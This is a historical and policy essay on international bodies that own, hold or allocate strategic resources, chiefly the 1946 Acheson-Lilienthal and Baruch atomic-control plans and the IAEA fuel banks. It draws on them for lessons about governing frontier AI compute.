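# International bodies that own or monopolise a strategic resource, and what they show for frontier AI compute

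## Ownership, custody, allocation and veto: four powers over a resource

Since the Second World War, governments have several times created, or tried to create, international bodies to own a strategic resource or hold the sole right to distribute it. The resources were uranium, coal and steel, communications satellites, deep-seabed minerals and reserves of reactor fuel. Some of these bodies still exist, and one never got past the proposal stage. Researchers have lately returned to this history for guidance on frontier compute, the advanced AI chips and data centres needed to train and run the most capable AI systems. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case alone. Critics often argue that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the comparison to help, but Hatz replies that learning which nuclear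 policies would fail for AI is also useful.

"International control" can mean very different things. A body may own uranium without having physical custody of it, or decide who receives uranium that it does not own. Most of the precedents only make sense when these powers are considered separately.

### Uranium and compute

The nuclear precedents all concern some stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that take uranium from the ground into a reactor and out again. Miners dig up ore and mills extract the uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need a higher share. Enrichment plants therefore turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and raise the share of uranium-235. Reactor fuel typically contains 3 to 5 percent, and anything under 20 percent counts as low-enriched uranium. The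 same technology can also produce material for a bomb, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel until someone separates it chemically. Separated plutonium can go into a weapon or back into a reactor. Specialists call uranium-235, plutonium and similar materials fissile.

Frontier compute consists of warehouses full of specialised chips, with enough electricity to run and cool them. Developers train a large AI model by spreading one calculation over many thousands of chips at once. Epoch AI, a research group, counts the chips in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the peak performance of a single H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. By its estimates for late 2026, the largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.475 million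 H100s and 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. The leading sites of mid-2024 had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Operators can divide a site among many users and jobs, so not every site serves a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Why governments would hand a resource over

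*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* makes the fullest early case for an international owner. This 1946 plan for atomic energy is named after Dean Acheson, then US under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants who wrote it. Rich uranium deposits occur in relatively few places, so states that want atomic energy compete for them. Lilienthal's group did not think that promises of peaceful use, checked by inspectors, would calm this rivalry, because they expected such a ban to encourage secret evasion. They reasoned that nations would have much less to race for if none were allowed to do the dangerous work.

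When only an international agency may mine uranium, violations are also easier to detect. Opening any other mine is itself a violation, a "red light" in the consultants' phrase, so inspectors don't have to work out what its owner intends to do with the uranium, as they would if anyone could mine for peaceful purposes.

Fair sharing is a separate reason, and it appeals most to states that have little of the resource. Article 2 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the current text of the treaty behind Euratom, requires the Community to see that everyone who needs uranium ore or reactor fuel can get it steadily and on fair terms. The same article covers supervision against diversion and the Community's right of ownership, so the drafters evidently had more than one purpose in mind.

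Advocates of controls on AI chips rely mostly on detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats chips as the main physical component of AI development. It argues that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and verify what those chips are doing, they can be confident that nobody is running a dangerous project in secret. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a 2024 argument that this might work because outsiders can detect and count computing power, an owner can shut others out of it, and a handful of firms control its manufacture.

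An international body can hold these powers without controlling a whole field. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considered a monopoly (an exclusive legal right) over all of atomic energy but rejected it because the drawbacks might be great enough to make international control unattainable. It proposed that an international agency carry out the dangerous steps and leave the rest in national and private hands.

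### One cylinder, four powers

Ownership is legal title to a resource and custody is physical possession of it, and a body can have one without the other. Allocation authority is the power to decide who receives the resource, how much they receive and on what terms. A veto is the power of one state or group to stop a decision or a delivery.

Suppose an international agency owns a cylinder of low-enriched uranium. The cylinder sits in a warehouse in state A, which supplies the guards, the crane and the export licence. A board of fifteen governments decides who may have the uranium. State B has a reactor that is running short of fuel because its usual supplier cut it off over a political quarrel, so B applies to the board and offers to pay. The railway from A to B crosses state C.

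B gets its fuel only if the board, A and C all cooperate. The board can reject the request, even if the agency wants to send the cylinder. If the board approves it, A's customs service may find a problem with the paperwork that takes a year to resolve, or C may close the railway line after A has loaded the train. In each case the agency still owns the cylinder, but B's reactor shuts down.

If a new government in A seizes the uranium and claims ownership of it, the agency is left with a legal claim to material that A physically holds.

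Something close to this has happened in Niger, where the owner was a company. The French nuclear company Orano held 63.4 percent of SOMAÏR, the firm that ran the Arlit uranium mine, and a state company held the rest. After a military coup in July 2023, Niger revoked Orano's mining permits. Orano had lost operational control by December 2024, and Niger nationalised the firm in June 2025. In August 2026 Niger awarded the mining permit to a new state company (World Nuclear News, *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company*, 2026). But custody also had limits. According to Noude's *Uranium du Niger* (2026), a stock of uranium had been stuck at the airport in Niamey, the capital, since late 2025 because of the dispute with Orano, even though a Romanian company had reportedly offered to buy a third of it. Title can deter buyers and shippers and gives the owner standing in court,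 but it did not keep Orano in charge of the mine.

Lilienthal's consultants also did not believe the agency could defend its plants against the host country. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes any United Nations guard as "little more than a token".

Legal agreements can narrow the gap between title and control, as a real counterpart to the invented cylinder shows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civilian nuclear material, owns a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. The host agreement, reproduced in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), leaves storage to an operator with a Kazakh licence and applies Kazakh law except where the text provides otherwise. Under the exceptions, Kazakhstan may not search, confiscate or expropriate the uranium, and the IAEA may fit its own locks and seals. Only safety inspectors,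 the operator and emergency crews may enter without the consent of the IAEA's Director General. IAEA guidance explains that the Director General allocates the fuel under criteria that the IAEA's Board of Governors has approved. The IAEA also signed rail transit agreements with Russia and, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, with China. These terms reduce the risk of obstruction, but Kazakhstan still has the cylinders, so the protection depends on it keeping its promise not to interfere.

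The host country can also own the resource. Russia keeps a separate fuel reserve for the IAEA to draw on. In a chapter of *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, written around 2011 for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Zoryana Vovchok noted that Russia owns this uranium and holds it in its own facility under its own jurisdiction, so the legal terms could not simply be copied for the IAEA's own fuel bank. The IAEA can allocate fuel from the Russian reserve but has neither ownership nor custody of it.

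Control of AI compute is already split in a similar way. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a site in Memphis, and Anthropic as its user. Oracle owns the Texas site that OpenAI uses. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* describes deals under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the Colossus sites until May 2029, although either company could end them on 90 days' notice. An international body that bought such a site would therefore acquire only ownership. It would still need to settle who runs the machines, who allocates the computing time, and who can cut off the electricity.

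### Abuse, paralysis and distrust

A body with some of these powers can go wrong in several ways. Abuse is when it uses its power against its mandate to serve its officials or some of its members, as when eight of the fifteen governments on the board refuse B's request because they dislike B's foreign policy. Paralysis is when it cannot take the decisions its mandate requires, as when the board is still arguing after B's reactor has shut down. Distrust is when members believe that the body, or the states behind it, will not keep its promises. Distrust can arise without any misconduct, even before the body exists. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues which concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946, which proposed such an agency, because it looked like an attempt to cement US nuclear dominance.

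Distrust also leads to bypass, where states obtain the resource outside the body that claims the exclusive right to it. If B expects the board to fail it, B has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, and B's neighbours may then want one too.

Giving each of the fifteen governments a veto would prevent any bloc of eight from using the fuel against anyone, but it could also block many requests. Suppose each government, for its own reasons, objects to one request in twenty. If the objections are independent, the chance that a request survives all fifteen is 0.95^15, or about 46 percent, so more than half of all requests fail even though every member approves of 95 percent of them. Real objections tend to cluster on the same unpopular applicants, so the true failure rate would be lower, with refusals concentrated on those applicants. A simple majority rule would let nearly everything through,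 but would again allow a bloc of eight to use the fuel against others.

A veto over assigning fuel leaves the fuel in its warehouse, whereas a veto over punishing theft lets the thief go unpunished. A thief with a seat on the board could cast that veto itself.

Fixed criteria leave less to anyone's discretion, but they can still give some governments an indirect veto. One condition for drawing on the IAEA's fuel bank is that the Board of Governors has no issue under consideration about the applicant's safeguards, the inspection arrangements that check for diversion to weapons. This is a sensible rule against misuse, but governments able to keep such an issue open could keep the applicant out without voting on its fuel.

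Remedies for distrust also have drawbacks. Lilienthal's consultants proposed spreading the agency's plants among the nations, so that a government that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no lead over the others. This might well have reassured the rivals of the United States, where all the large plants then stood. But it would also have put dangerous plants within reach of more governments, and the agency could not have defended any of them.

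Governments have divided the four powers differently for each body. The entries below are based on each body's founding texts and early rules, which later practice did not always match.

| Body | Dates | Title | Custody | Allocation authority | Who could block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Proposed 1946, never created | Uranium, thorium, fissile material, dangerous plants | Mines, refineries and dangerous plants | Yes, by lease and licence | Left to negotiation |
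| European Coal and Steel Community | 1952–2002 | None | None | Production quotas in a glut, rationing in a shortage | Council of Ministers, over quotas |
| Euratom and its Supply Agency | 1958 to present | Enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use | None; holders keep and use the material | Yes, through supply contracts | European Commission, over the Agency |
| Intelsat | 1964; privatised 2001 | Satellites: members jointly, later the organisation | A US company as first manager | Yes, over satellite capacity | United States at first, through its voting share |
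| Inmarsat | 1979; privatised 1999 | Satellites, owned or leased | The organisation | Yes, over satellite capacity | No single member |
| International Seabed Authority | Treaty 1982, in force 1994 | Seabed minerals, on behalf of mankind | None | Yes, through mining contracts | A majority in any one chamber of its Council |
| Russian fuel reserve at Angarsk | Approved 2009 | Russia | Russia | IAEA | No state; Russia may end the agreement on a year's notice |
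| IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan | Approved 2010, operating since 2019 | IAEA | Kazakh operator | IAEA | No state; Kazakhstan promises not to obstruct |

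## Ownership in place of inspection: the Atomic Development Authority

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the official title of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, describes how Lilienthal and his four fellow consultants set out to design an inspection system but ended up recommending that an international agency own the mines and the plants. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, and Robert Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. Charles Thomas worked for Monsanto, Harry Winne for General Electric, and Lilienthal chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US government's regional power and dam agency. From late January 1946 they spent more than seven weeks on little else, visiting Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and consulting a technical committee on inspection. They had expected just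 to list some options with their strengths and weaknesses. By mid-March all five agreed on one plan, which they offered only as "a place to begin".

Their argument has four steps:

1. Inspectors alone cannot stop governments from turning their own nuclear plants to making weapons.
2. Only some nuclear activities bring a country closer to a bomb, and experts can list them.
3. If the law reserves those activities for an international agency, anyone else who carries them out has given a warning, whatever the motive.
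4. The agency therefore has to own and run the dangerous plants itself.

### Why inspection alone would fail

Uranium for power stations and uranium for bombs go through nearly the same stages, so inspectors of national plants would have to judge the operators' intentions at each one, from the mine onwards.

Barnard and colleagues wrote that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need an estimated 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of preventing diversion. The inspectors would have to check people as well as gauges and account books, question staff of any rank, and keep track of the country's scientists, probably including its students. Firms would fear for their trade secrets. The consultants thought Americans would hate such inspection as much as anyone.

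The consultants also doubted that capable people would apply to be inspectors. Someone who understood reactors well enough to detect skilled cheating would probably rather build them, and the consultants feared that a job that was only policing would attract the kind of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research would also soon fall behind, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

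Inspection could also make governments more suspicious of each other. An inspector who questions a foreign engineer implies that the engineer's government may be lying. A government that suspects its neighbour of secret work has a reason to start its own.

The IAEA has since inspected nationally owned plants for decades, so recruitment and friction were probably less crippling than the consultants feared. But part of their argument doesn't depend on how good the inspectors are. A government could run a plant honestly under perfect inspection for ten years, then change its mind, and it would already have the plant. The consultants wanted such plants out of national hands altogether.

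### What counts as dangerous

A country that wants a bomb has to obtain the raw material, make plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality in sufficient quantity, and turn the result into a weapon. Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if the installation, as built or after subtle alterations, would complete any one of these steps. A uranium mine is dangerous by this test, even though it cannot be used to make weapons without a great deal of other equipment.

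The consultants classed four activities as dangerous: prospecting for, mining and refining uranium (and to a lesser extent thorium); enrichment; running reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it; and research on atomic explosives. They considered radioactive tracers for medicine and research safe, along with small reactors that could never produce much fissile material. Larger power reactors were a marginal case, safe only if they ran on specially treated fuel under some supervision.

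The list could be this short because every route to an explosive starts with uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can yield an explosive too, but only with the help of a fair amount of uranium, so the consultants included it mainly as insurance against uranium leaking out of the system. One high official had reportedly predicted that people would soon extract atomic energy from common materials such as clay, which would have made control of mines pointless.

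The list makes evidence much easier to interpret. If twenty countries each run a plutonium reactor and one of them means to divert the plutonium, finding a reactor in a given country leaves the chance that it is the cheat at one in twenty. The chance changes if only the agency may run such reactors, the cheat builds one anyway, and each honest government has a one-in-a-thousand chance of building one through some muddle. A country found with an unauthorised reactor is then the cheat with a probability of about 98 percent. These figures are invented, but the rule itself produces the large increase, and advocates of controls on AI chips hope for a similar one.

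The rule helps inspectors interpret a reactor more than it helps them find one. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* answers that getting from the mine to the bomb takes many separate, conspicuous undertakings. A government might hide one of them, but the consultants thought it could not hide the whole of a programme large enough to threaten anyone.

### From a ban to an owner

A complete ban on uranium mining would give the same warning, since any mine would be suspicious, and no agency would need to own one. The consultants knew that some people wanted to abandon the subject and outlaw further research. They thought that suppressing curiosity had always failed, and that nations would not give up the benefits of atomic energy in medicine, research and electricity.

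The safe activities also depend on the dangerous ones, because a licensed power reactor needs fissile material that only a dangerous plant can make. Barnard and colleagues calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that produced its fuel. If nations were not to run those dangerous reactors, an international body had to.

As an owner, the Authority could also leave a deposit in the ground if the output would be too hard to audit, or choose the enrichment method that was easiest to monitor, whereas an inspector has to take the plant as it is. The Authority would also learn from running the operations itself. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that an agency confined to policing would soon know too little to recognise a new danger, and would neither attract nor keep the scientists it needed.

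I find the first of these reasons the weakest, because it shows only that someone other than a national government must make the fuel, and a consortium of companies might do that under contract. The consultants needed the agency itself to make the fuel mostly so that it would be competent.

### What the Authority would own and run

The Authority would hold legal title to the world's useful uranium and thorium, or control them through leases. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that it run the mines and refineries, keep the stockpiles, and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium. Its geologists would survey the world continuously to find ore and to learn where someone else might mine in secret. It would also own and operate the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium.

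Those reactors produce a great deal of heat, and a power station can hardly be run without regard to the host country's grid. The consultants suggested that the Authority hand over electricity, or even just steam, at the edge of the plant and let the host nation decide who got it.

Nations and companies would run the safe reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. They would hold the fuel, but the Authority would own it and, like a landlord, have a right of entry under the lease. The Authority would "denature" the fuel by mixing in another isotope (a variant of the same element) that spoiled it for bombs but not for reactors. It would also review each power reactor's design to check that there was no place to insert uranium or thorium, from which an operator could breed new bomb material. Any iron or lead in the structure might have to be impossible to remove. Engineers from the Authority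 would visit often, mainly to give advice, and would notice anything odd.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests allocating the safe power plants by competitive bidding. Countries with expensive alternatives would bid more than those with plenty of coal or water power. This would save conventional fuel, though a rich country with expensive coal could presumably outbid a poor one with no coal.

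The Authority might also suspect a site it had no right to enter. The consultants proposed that it present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in. They admitted that the idea raised "a host of questions", and an obvious one is what happens if the government refuses.

Most surprisingly, the Authority would do weapons research itself. If a new kind of bomb needed less material, or material that everyone had thought harmless, the list of dangerous activities would be wrong, and the consultants wanted the Authority to be the first to discover this. Oppenheimer (1947), in *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*, told a UN committee that one or two laboratories might be enough. They could, for example, try to make a denatured material explode.

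Oppenheimer wanted a small research monopoly, covering explosives, reactor work that used large amounts of explosive or potentially explosive material, and possibly the use of radioactive waste as a poison. He saw little point in forbidding people to think about bombs, and preferred to forbid only work that required a significant quantity of nuclear fuel, because a competent agency would know where the fuel was. He also wanted the agency to publish what it learned about explosives, because he thought secret knowledge was more dangerous than shared knowledge in a world with such an agency. A drawback is that a government that seized a plant would already have a good idea of what to do with its output.

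### Limits on the Authority

An agency with this much property could itself become a threat. To guard against this, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relies mainly on keeping the agency's monopoly narrow. A UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the agency roughly as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversee American agencies. The report also calls for staff from many countries and a charter that spells out, as far as practicable, which activities belong to whom.

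The Authority would still have been very large. If dangerous reactors had to supply half of the world's atomic power, the Authority would have produced about that share. Oppenheimer guessed that a flourishing agency might employ ten percent of the world's physicists and chemists, and perhaps five percent of its chemical and mining engineers. The consultants said much less about how governments could stop the Authority from favouring some members than about how to stop a member from stealing from it.

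To guard against robbery, the charter would spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations according to a strategic plan. It would also keep stocks small, and denatured or dilute where practicable, so that a thief would find little material ready for use.

### A seizure, step by step

Suppose the Authority runs plutonium plants in six countries, and one of those governments sends troops to seize the plants on its territory. The Authority has only a token guard, which surrenders, and every other government learns of the seizure at once. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that the country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war.

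The other five can spend that year trying to stop D by pressure or force. They can also take over the plants on their own soil. If they do so on the same day as D, and all six have equal plants and skill, they will have weapons when D does and the seizure will have gained D nothing. If they argue for three months first, D will be three months ahead, however long the bombs take to build.

Preparation changes the result. If D has quietly got its workshops ready and cuts six months from the year it would otherwise need, it has weapons at month six. Rivals who hesitated for three months have theirs at month fifteen, nine months after D. Only the year is the consultants' figure; the others are illustrative. The consultants would have expected the Authority to notice forbidden work on explosives. But Oppenheimer doubted that anyone could stop general staffs from thinking about targets, bombers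 and fuses, and he would have hesitated to prohibit it, so D could lawfully have done some of its preparation on paper.

Small countries gain less from the arrangement. The consultants carefully promised only that no *major power* would need to feel insecure, since a small neighbour of D with no plant of its own would have nothing to take over. If the balance works as designed, the crisis ends with six governments holding plutonium plants and a reason to use them. The consultants accepted this. They claimed to have removed the danger of a surprise attack, and the plan does look strong on that point.

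The balance would also come late. The Authority would take control of raw materials first and American plants later, on a schedule that governments had yet to negotiate. Barnard and colleagues assured their American readers that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position" on atomic weapons. Other governments could also read this assurance, and the order of the stages became one of the points in dispute with the Soviet Union.

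### Denaturing

Time magazine called the claim about denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan, because denaturing would let the Authority hand out nuclear fuel freely. The consultants could not explain the technique without revealing secrets, and the public took the claim as almost a guarantee.

On 9 April 1946, twelve days after releasing the report, the State Department (1946) published a correction signed by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, two of the five consultants. Denaturing adds an isotope with the same chemical properties as the explosive, so ordinary chemistry cannot remove it, but a plant like those at Oak Ridge can, even a smaller one. For some materials, denaturing would make a bomb much less effective but still possible. The scientists concluded that denaturing would probably help but that no system could rely on it alone.

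How much time it buys depends on what the thief already has:

| Starting point | Estimated delay | What the thief gets | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seized Authority plant | A year or more | Enough weapons to influence a war | *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* |
| Denatured fuel from one licensed power reactor | Two or three years | A small number of weapons | Barnard and colleagues |
| Denatured material, with a separation plant still to build | One to three years | A significant number of weapons | State Department |
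| Denatured material, with a separation plant ready | Some months | Significant production | State Department |

The last two rows differ only in whether the thief has a hidden plant. The scientists warned that without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed, it would be unwise to count on even a year. So the value of denaturing depends on finding secret sites, a task the consultants had hoped to keep small. James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, had already complained that the draft played down inspection too much.

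The consultants never said that denaturing was enough, and wrote that future developments might make denatured material usable in bombs. A year later Oppenheimer told the UN committee that neither he nor, as far as he knew, any of his American colleagues could say how useful denaturing would be. Low-enriched uranium works on the same principle, with uranium-238 diluting the uranium-235, and it remains an obstacle to making a bomb for anyone without an enrichment plant. But the larger hope was for fuel that nations could hold under light supervision, and by the early 1970s nobody had shown that this worked in practice.

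The plan needed denaturing, or something like it, to keep the Authority small. Without it, the licensed power reactors, which were to supply about half of all atomic electricity, would no longer count as safe. Either the Authority could take them over, and would then own practically the whole industry, or nations could keep them under heavy inspection, which the consultants had rejected as unworkable.

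### A line that moves

Barnard and colleagues wrote that the boundary between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to redraw it would not deserve confidence. They noted that the Oak Ridge enrichment plants were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but that no law of nature required this. Gas centrifuges have since replaced plants of that kind and use a small fraction of the electricity. The consultants had wanted the Authority to keep informed about power demand, partly because enrichment used so much, but power demand is now a much less useful sign of enrichment.

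Some of the consultants' forecasts were too confident. They thought that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion of light elements on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a bomb in 1952. That bomb needed a fission explosion to set it off, so control of uranium would still have covered it. The consultants were more wrong about geology. They hoped that the area the Authority needed to survey would shrink as it ruled out regions, but prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

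Redrawing the line is a political problem as much as a technical one. If a discovery makes a licensed type of reactor dangerous, someone has to take it away from the nations that have built it and come to depend on its power. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* leaves open whether the nations, a UN organ or the Authority's own administrators should decide. Nations that own the reactors have a strong incentive to refuse. Administrators who can declare an activity dangerous can also enlarge their own monopoly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were being cautious or seeking power, especially if the Authority had the best experts. The consultants thought these difficulties manageable but did not explain how to manage them.

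### Would anyone act on the warning?

The whole plan is meant to produce a clear, early signal of a violation. John Hancock, a member of the American delegation to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, heard Oppenheimer discuss it on 5 April 1946 and was not convinced. He noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer seemed to have great faith that the American people would act quickly if a country broke the rules. Hancock thought of German and Japanese rearmament, which everyone had known about and nobody had stopped. He doubted that Americans would use atomic bombs on a country merely for breaking an agreement, and he called this the crux of the issue.

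The consultants had a partial answer. Earlier violations had been ambiguous, or at least deniable, but the seizure of an international plant would be unmistakable. That would make it harder for governments to pretend that nothing had happened, but it would not make them willing to fight.

They also answered doubters more broadly by asking, "What are the alternatives?" The American monopoly was going to end anyway, and the risk of trying seemed modest. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. Hancock recorded Oppenheimer's view that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible" with the Russian one, but that the United States should still make an honourable offer and find out whether the Russians were willing to cooperate.

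According to the Global Governance Forum, Bernard Baruch, who led the American delegation, objected that the plan would only alert the world when a state began to rearm, and he looked for a way to enforce it.

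## The dispute over who would control the Atomic Development Authority

Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The UN had created this commission of twelve countries in January to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. On 19 June the Soviet Union answered with its own plan, and the two sides argued for more than three years.

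### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept most of the consultants' design, including an international agency that would own or manage the dangerous plants. His largest change was to call for penalties in the treaty. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says the earlier report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that Washington mistrusted Moscow. Baruch's speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists the offences to be punished. They include possessing a bomb, separating bomb material illegally, seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority, obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence.

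Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed, so any of the five could block action against itself. Baruch demanded that "there must be no veto" for violators, though he said he meant this only for atomic energy. He wanted the change because, like the consultants, he estimated that the seizure of a plant would give about a year's warning, or less, which he thought was too short for a long debate.

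Several prominent Americans thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the Security Council veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these negotiations, list Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace among the critics. Wallace argued that if a government broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, up to declaring war, whatever the Council's rules. He thought a ban on vetoes would not make them any more willing to fight. But Baruch had told the public that banning vetoes was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

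Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so Soviet officials would have to show foreign surveyors their deposits while the Americans still had their bombs and the plants to make more. The United States could then leave with the survey results, having given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. He said the United States was asking to see both before it decided whether to keep playing.

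Baruch was less ambitious about mines than Lilienthal's group, which had wanted the Authority to run them. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, mining executives lobbied Baruch against this, and one warned that an international administration would upset wages. Hancock argued that a country whose economy depended on a mine would never accept a foreign owner if uranium was merely a by-product. Baruch settled on the vaguer word "dominion". The Authority would own uranium once someone had mined it, but nations and companies could keep the mines. Inspectors would then have to check the output of lawful mines that other people ran, which was part of the work Lilienthal's group had hoped to avoid. Some of the American delegates had objected to international ownership before Gromyko did.

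### Ban first, control later

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his counter-plan on 19 June. Governments would sign a convention promising never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and storing them, and to destroy all existing ones within three months. Within six months, each government would pass laws with severe penalties for violations. A committee would study how to ensure compliance, and the Security Council veto would remain.

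Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so the Soviet Union would give up nothing in the first step. If a government then built bombs in secret before anyone had agreed on inspections, it would be the only one that had them. The penalties were also weak in the most important case, because a government that had ordered the bombs would have to enforce the law against itself. Wu quotes a historian's judgement that Gromyko's proposals "really constituted no plan at all", and that the Soviet side was deliberately vague about control.

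Gromyko gave his reasons two years later, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that the only proper purpose of control was to enforce a ban, so governments should agree on the ban first. To those who said that a state might break the ban, he replied that the same could be said of any treaty, yet governments still signed treaties. But most treaties do not require a country to destroy its most powerful weapon relying on a rival's promise.

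His argument about timing was better. The American plan included a detailed programme for controlling raw materials but no date for controlling the plants that made nuclear fuel. "Are raw materials more dangerous than, for example, the atomic bomb?" he asked. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed to inspect every existing fuel plant as soon as the treaty came into force, and later agreed that inspection of the mines should start at the same time. The American delegates refused to discuss dates, saying the stages could be settled later.

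The Soviet position on inspection had already changed considerably, as the historian David Holloway recounts from Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In July 1946 Gromyko had said that inspection was incompatible with sovereignty and that people greatly exaggerated its importance. That October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and in June 1947 the Soviet delegation submitted the details. Inspectors would have periodic access to mines, plants and stockpiles, and could open a special investigation if they had grounds to suspect a violation.

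By late 1948 the Soviet Union was offering to sign the ban and the control treaty together. Holloway doesn't take these concessions as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement. They do show that the two sides could move closer on timing and inspection, but the two sides could not do so on ownership.

### The Soviet case against an international owner

Gromyko told the Security Council that his government would never put its economy, or any branch of it, under foreign control. He saw no need for foreign ownership because inspectors could check a plant without owning it. Soviet delegates also worried about what the Authority's staff would learn. Andrei Vyshinsky, a Soviet delegate to the General Assembly, said the plan would give the inspectors, and through them American commanders, a complete map of military targets in his country. In the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary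 Meeting* (1948), the Yugoslav delegate, Ristic, predicted "a vast international espionage centre".

The economic objection was that the Authority could refuse a country licences or fuel. A government that planned to power a new industrial region with reactors would need a licence from the Authority to build them and the Authority's fuel to run them, so the Authority could hold up the whole region by delaying either. Vyshinsky said that such a body could very easily paralyse the development of many countries. Clementis of Czechoslovakia made the same complaint about a "super-trust" in the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949). He added that American leaders feared what large-scale atomic power would do to capitalism.

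Clementis's theory of American motives is hard to believe, since Baruch had made promoting peaceful uses one of the Authority's duties. The worry about refusals was more reasonable, although no country yet had a nuclear power station and nobody knew how much a country would lose from a refusal. International ownership also had critics outside the Soviet bloc. India's delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, supported the Western proposals in substance but would not accept international ownership of uranium while oil stayed in private hands.

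Soviet delegates expected to lose every vote, so they feared the Authority would refuse their requests. Gromyko described it as "a sort of international trust" that American financial and industrial monopolies would run as they saw fit. Skobeltsyn said in 1946 that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American", as Zaidi and Dafoe report.

The commission's vote on its first report suggests that the Soviet side would have been outvoted on the Authority's board, though it doesn't support the theory about monopolies. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. If the same twelve countries had sat on the board and divided the same way, the Soviet side would have lost under a simple majority (seven votes), a two-thirds majority (eight) or a three-quarters majority (nine). It could have blocked a decision only if the rules required eleven votes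 or gave it a veto. Baruch had spoken of removing the veto over punishment. The commission's first report also ruled it out for the Authority's ordinary work, so no government could use a veto to obstruct inspections or the Authority's other duties under the treaty.

Western governments said their allies voted with them because they agreed. That may well have been true, but it would have done little to reassure a government whose reactor application had just been rejected by ten votes to two.

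In its second report, in September 1947, the commission tried to limit what a majority could do. As Wu describes it, the Authority would own materials and plants as a trustee for all the signatories, and the treaty would closely restrict how it disposed of them. The treaty would also fix the principles for spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, because the commission thought this too important to leave to the Authority. The Authority would need each host country's agreement on where to put a plant.

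Vyshinsky suggested something similar in 1948, a system of quotas that would give each country a fair share of raw materials and fuel without international ownership. Fixed shares might have met part of the economic objection, because officials who can't change a country's share can't threaten to cut it, though they could still have delayed a licence. But according to a Soviet draft directive of November 1948, summarised in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, quotas would be useless without a ban on the weapons, a point on which the British and Americans disagreed.

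### The case against relying on inspection

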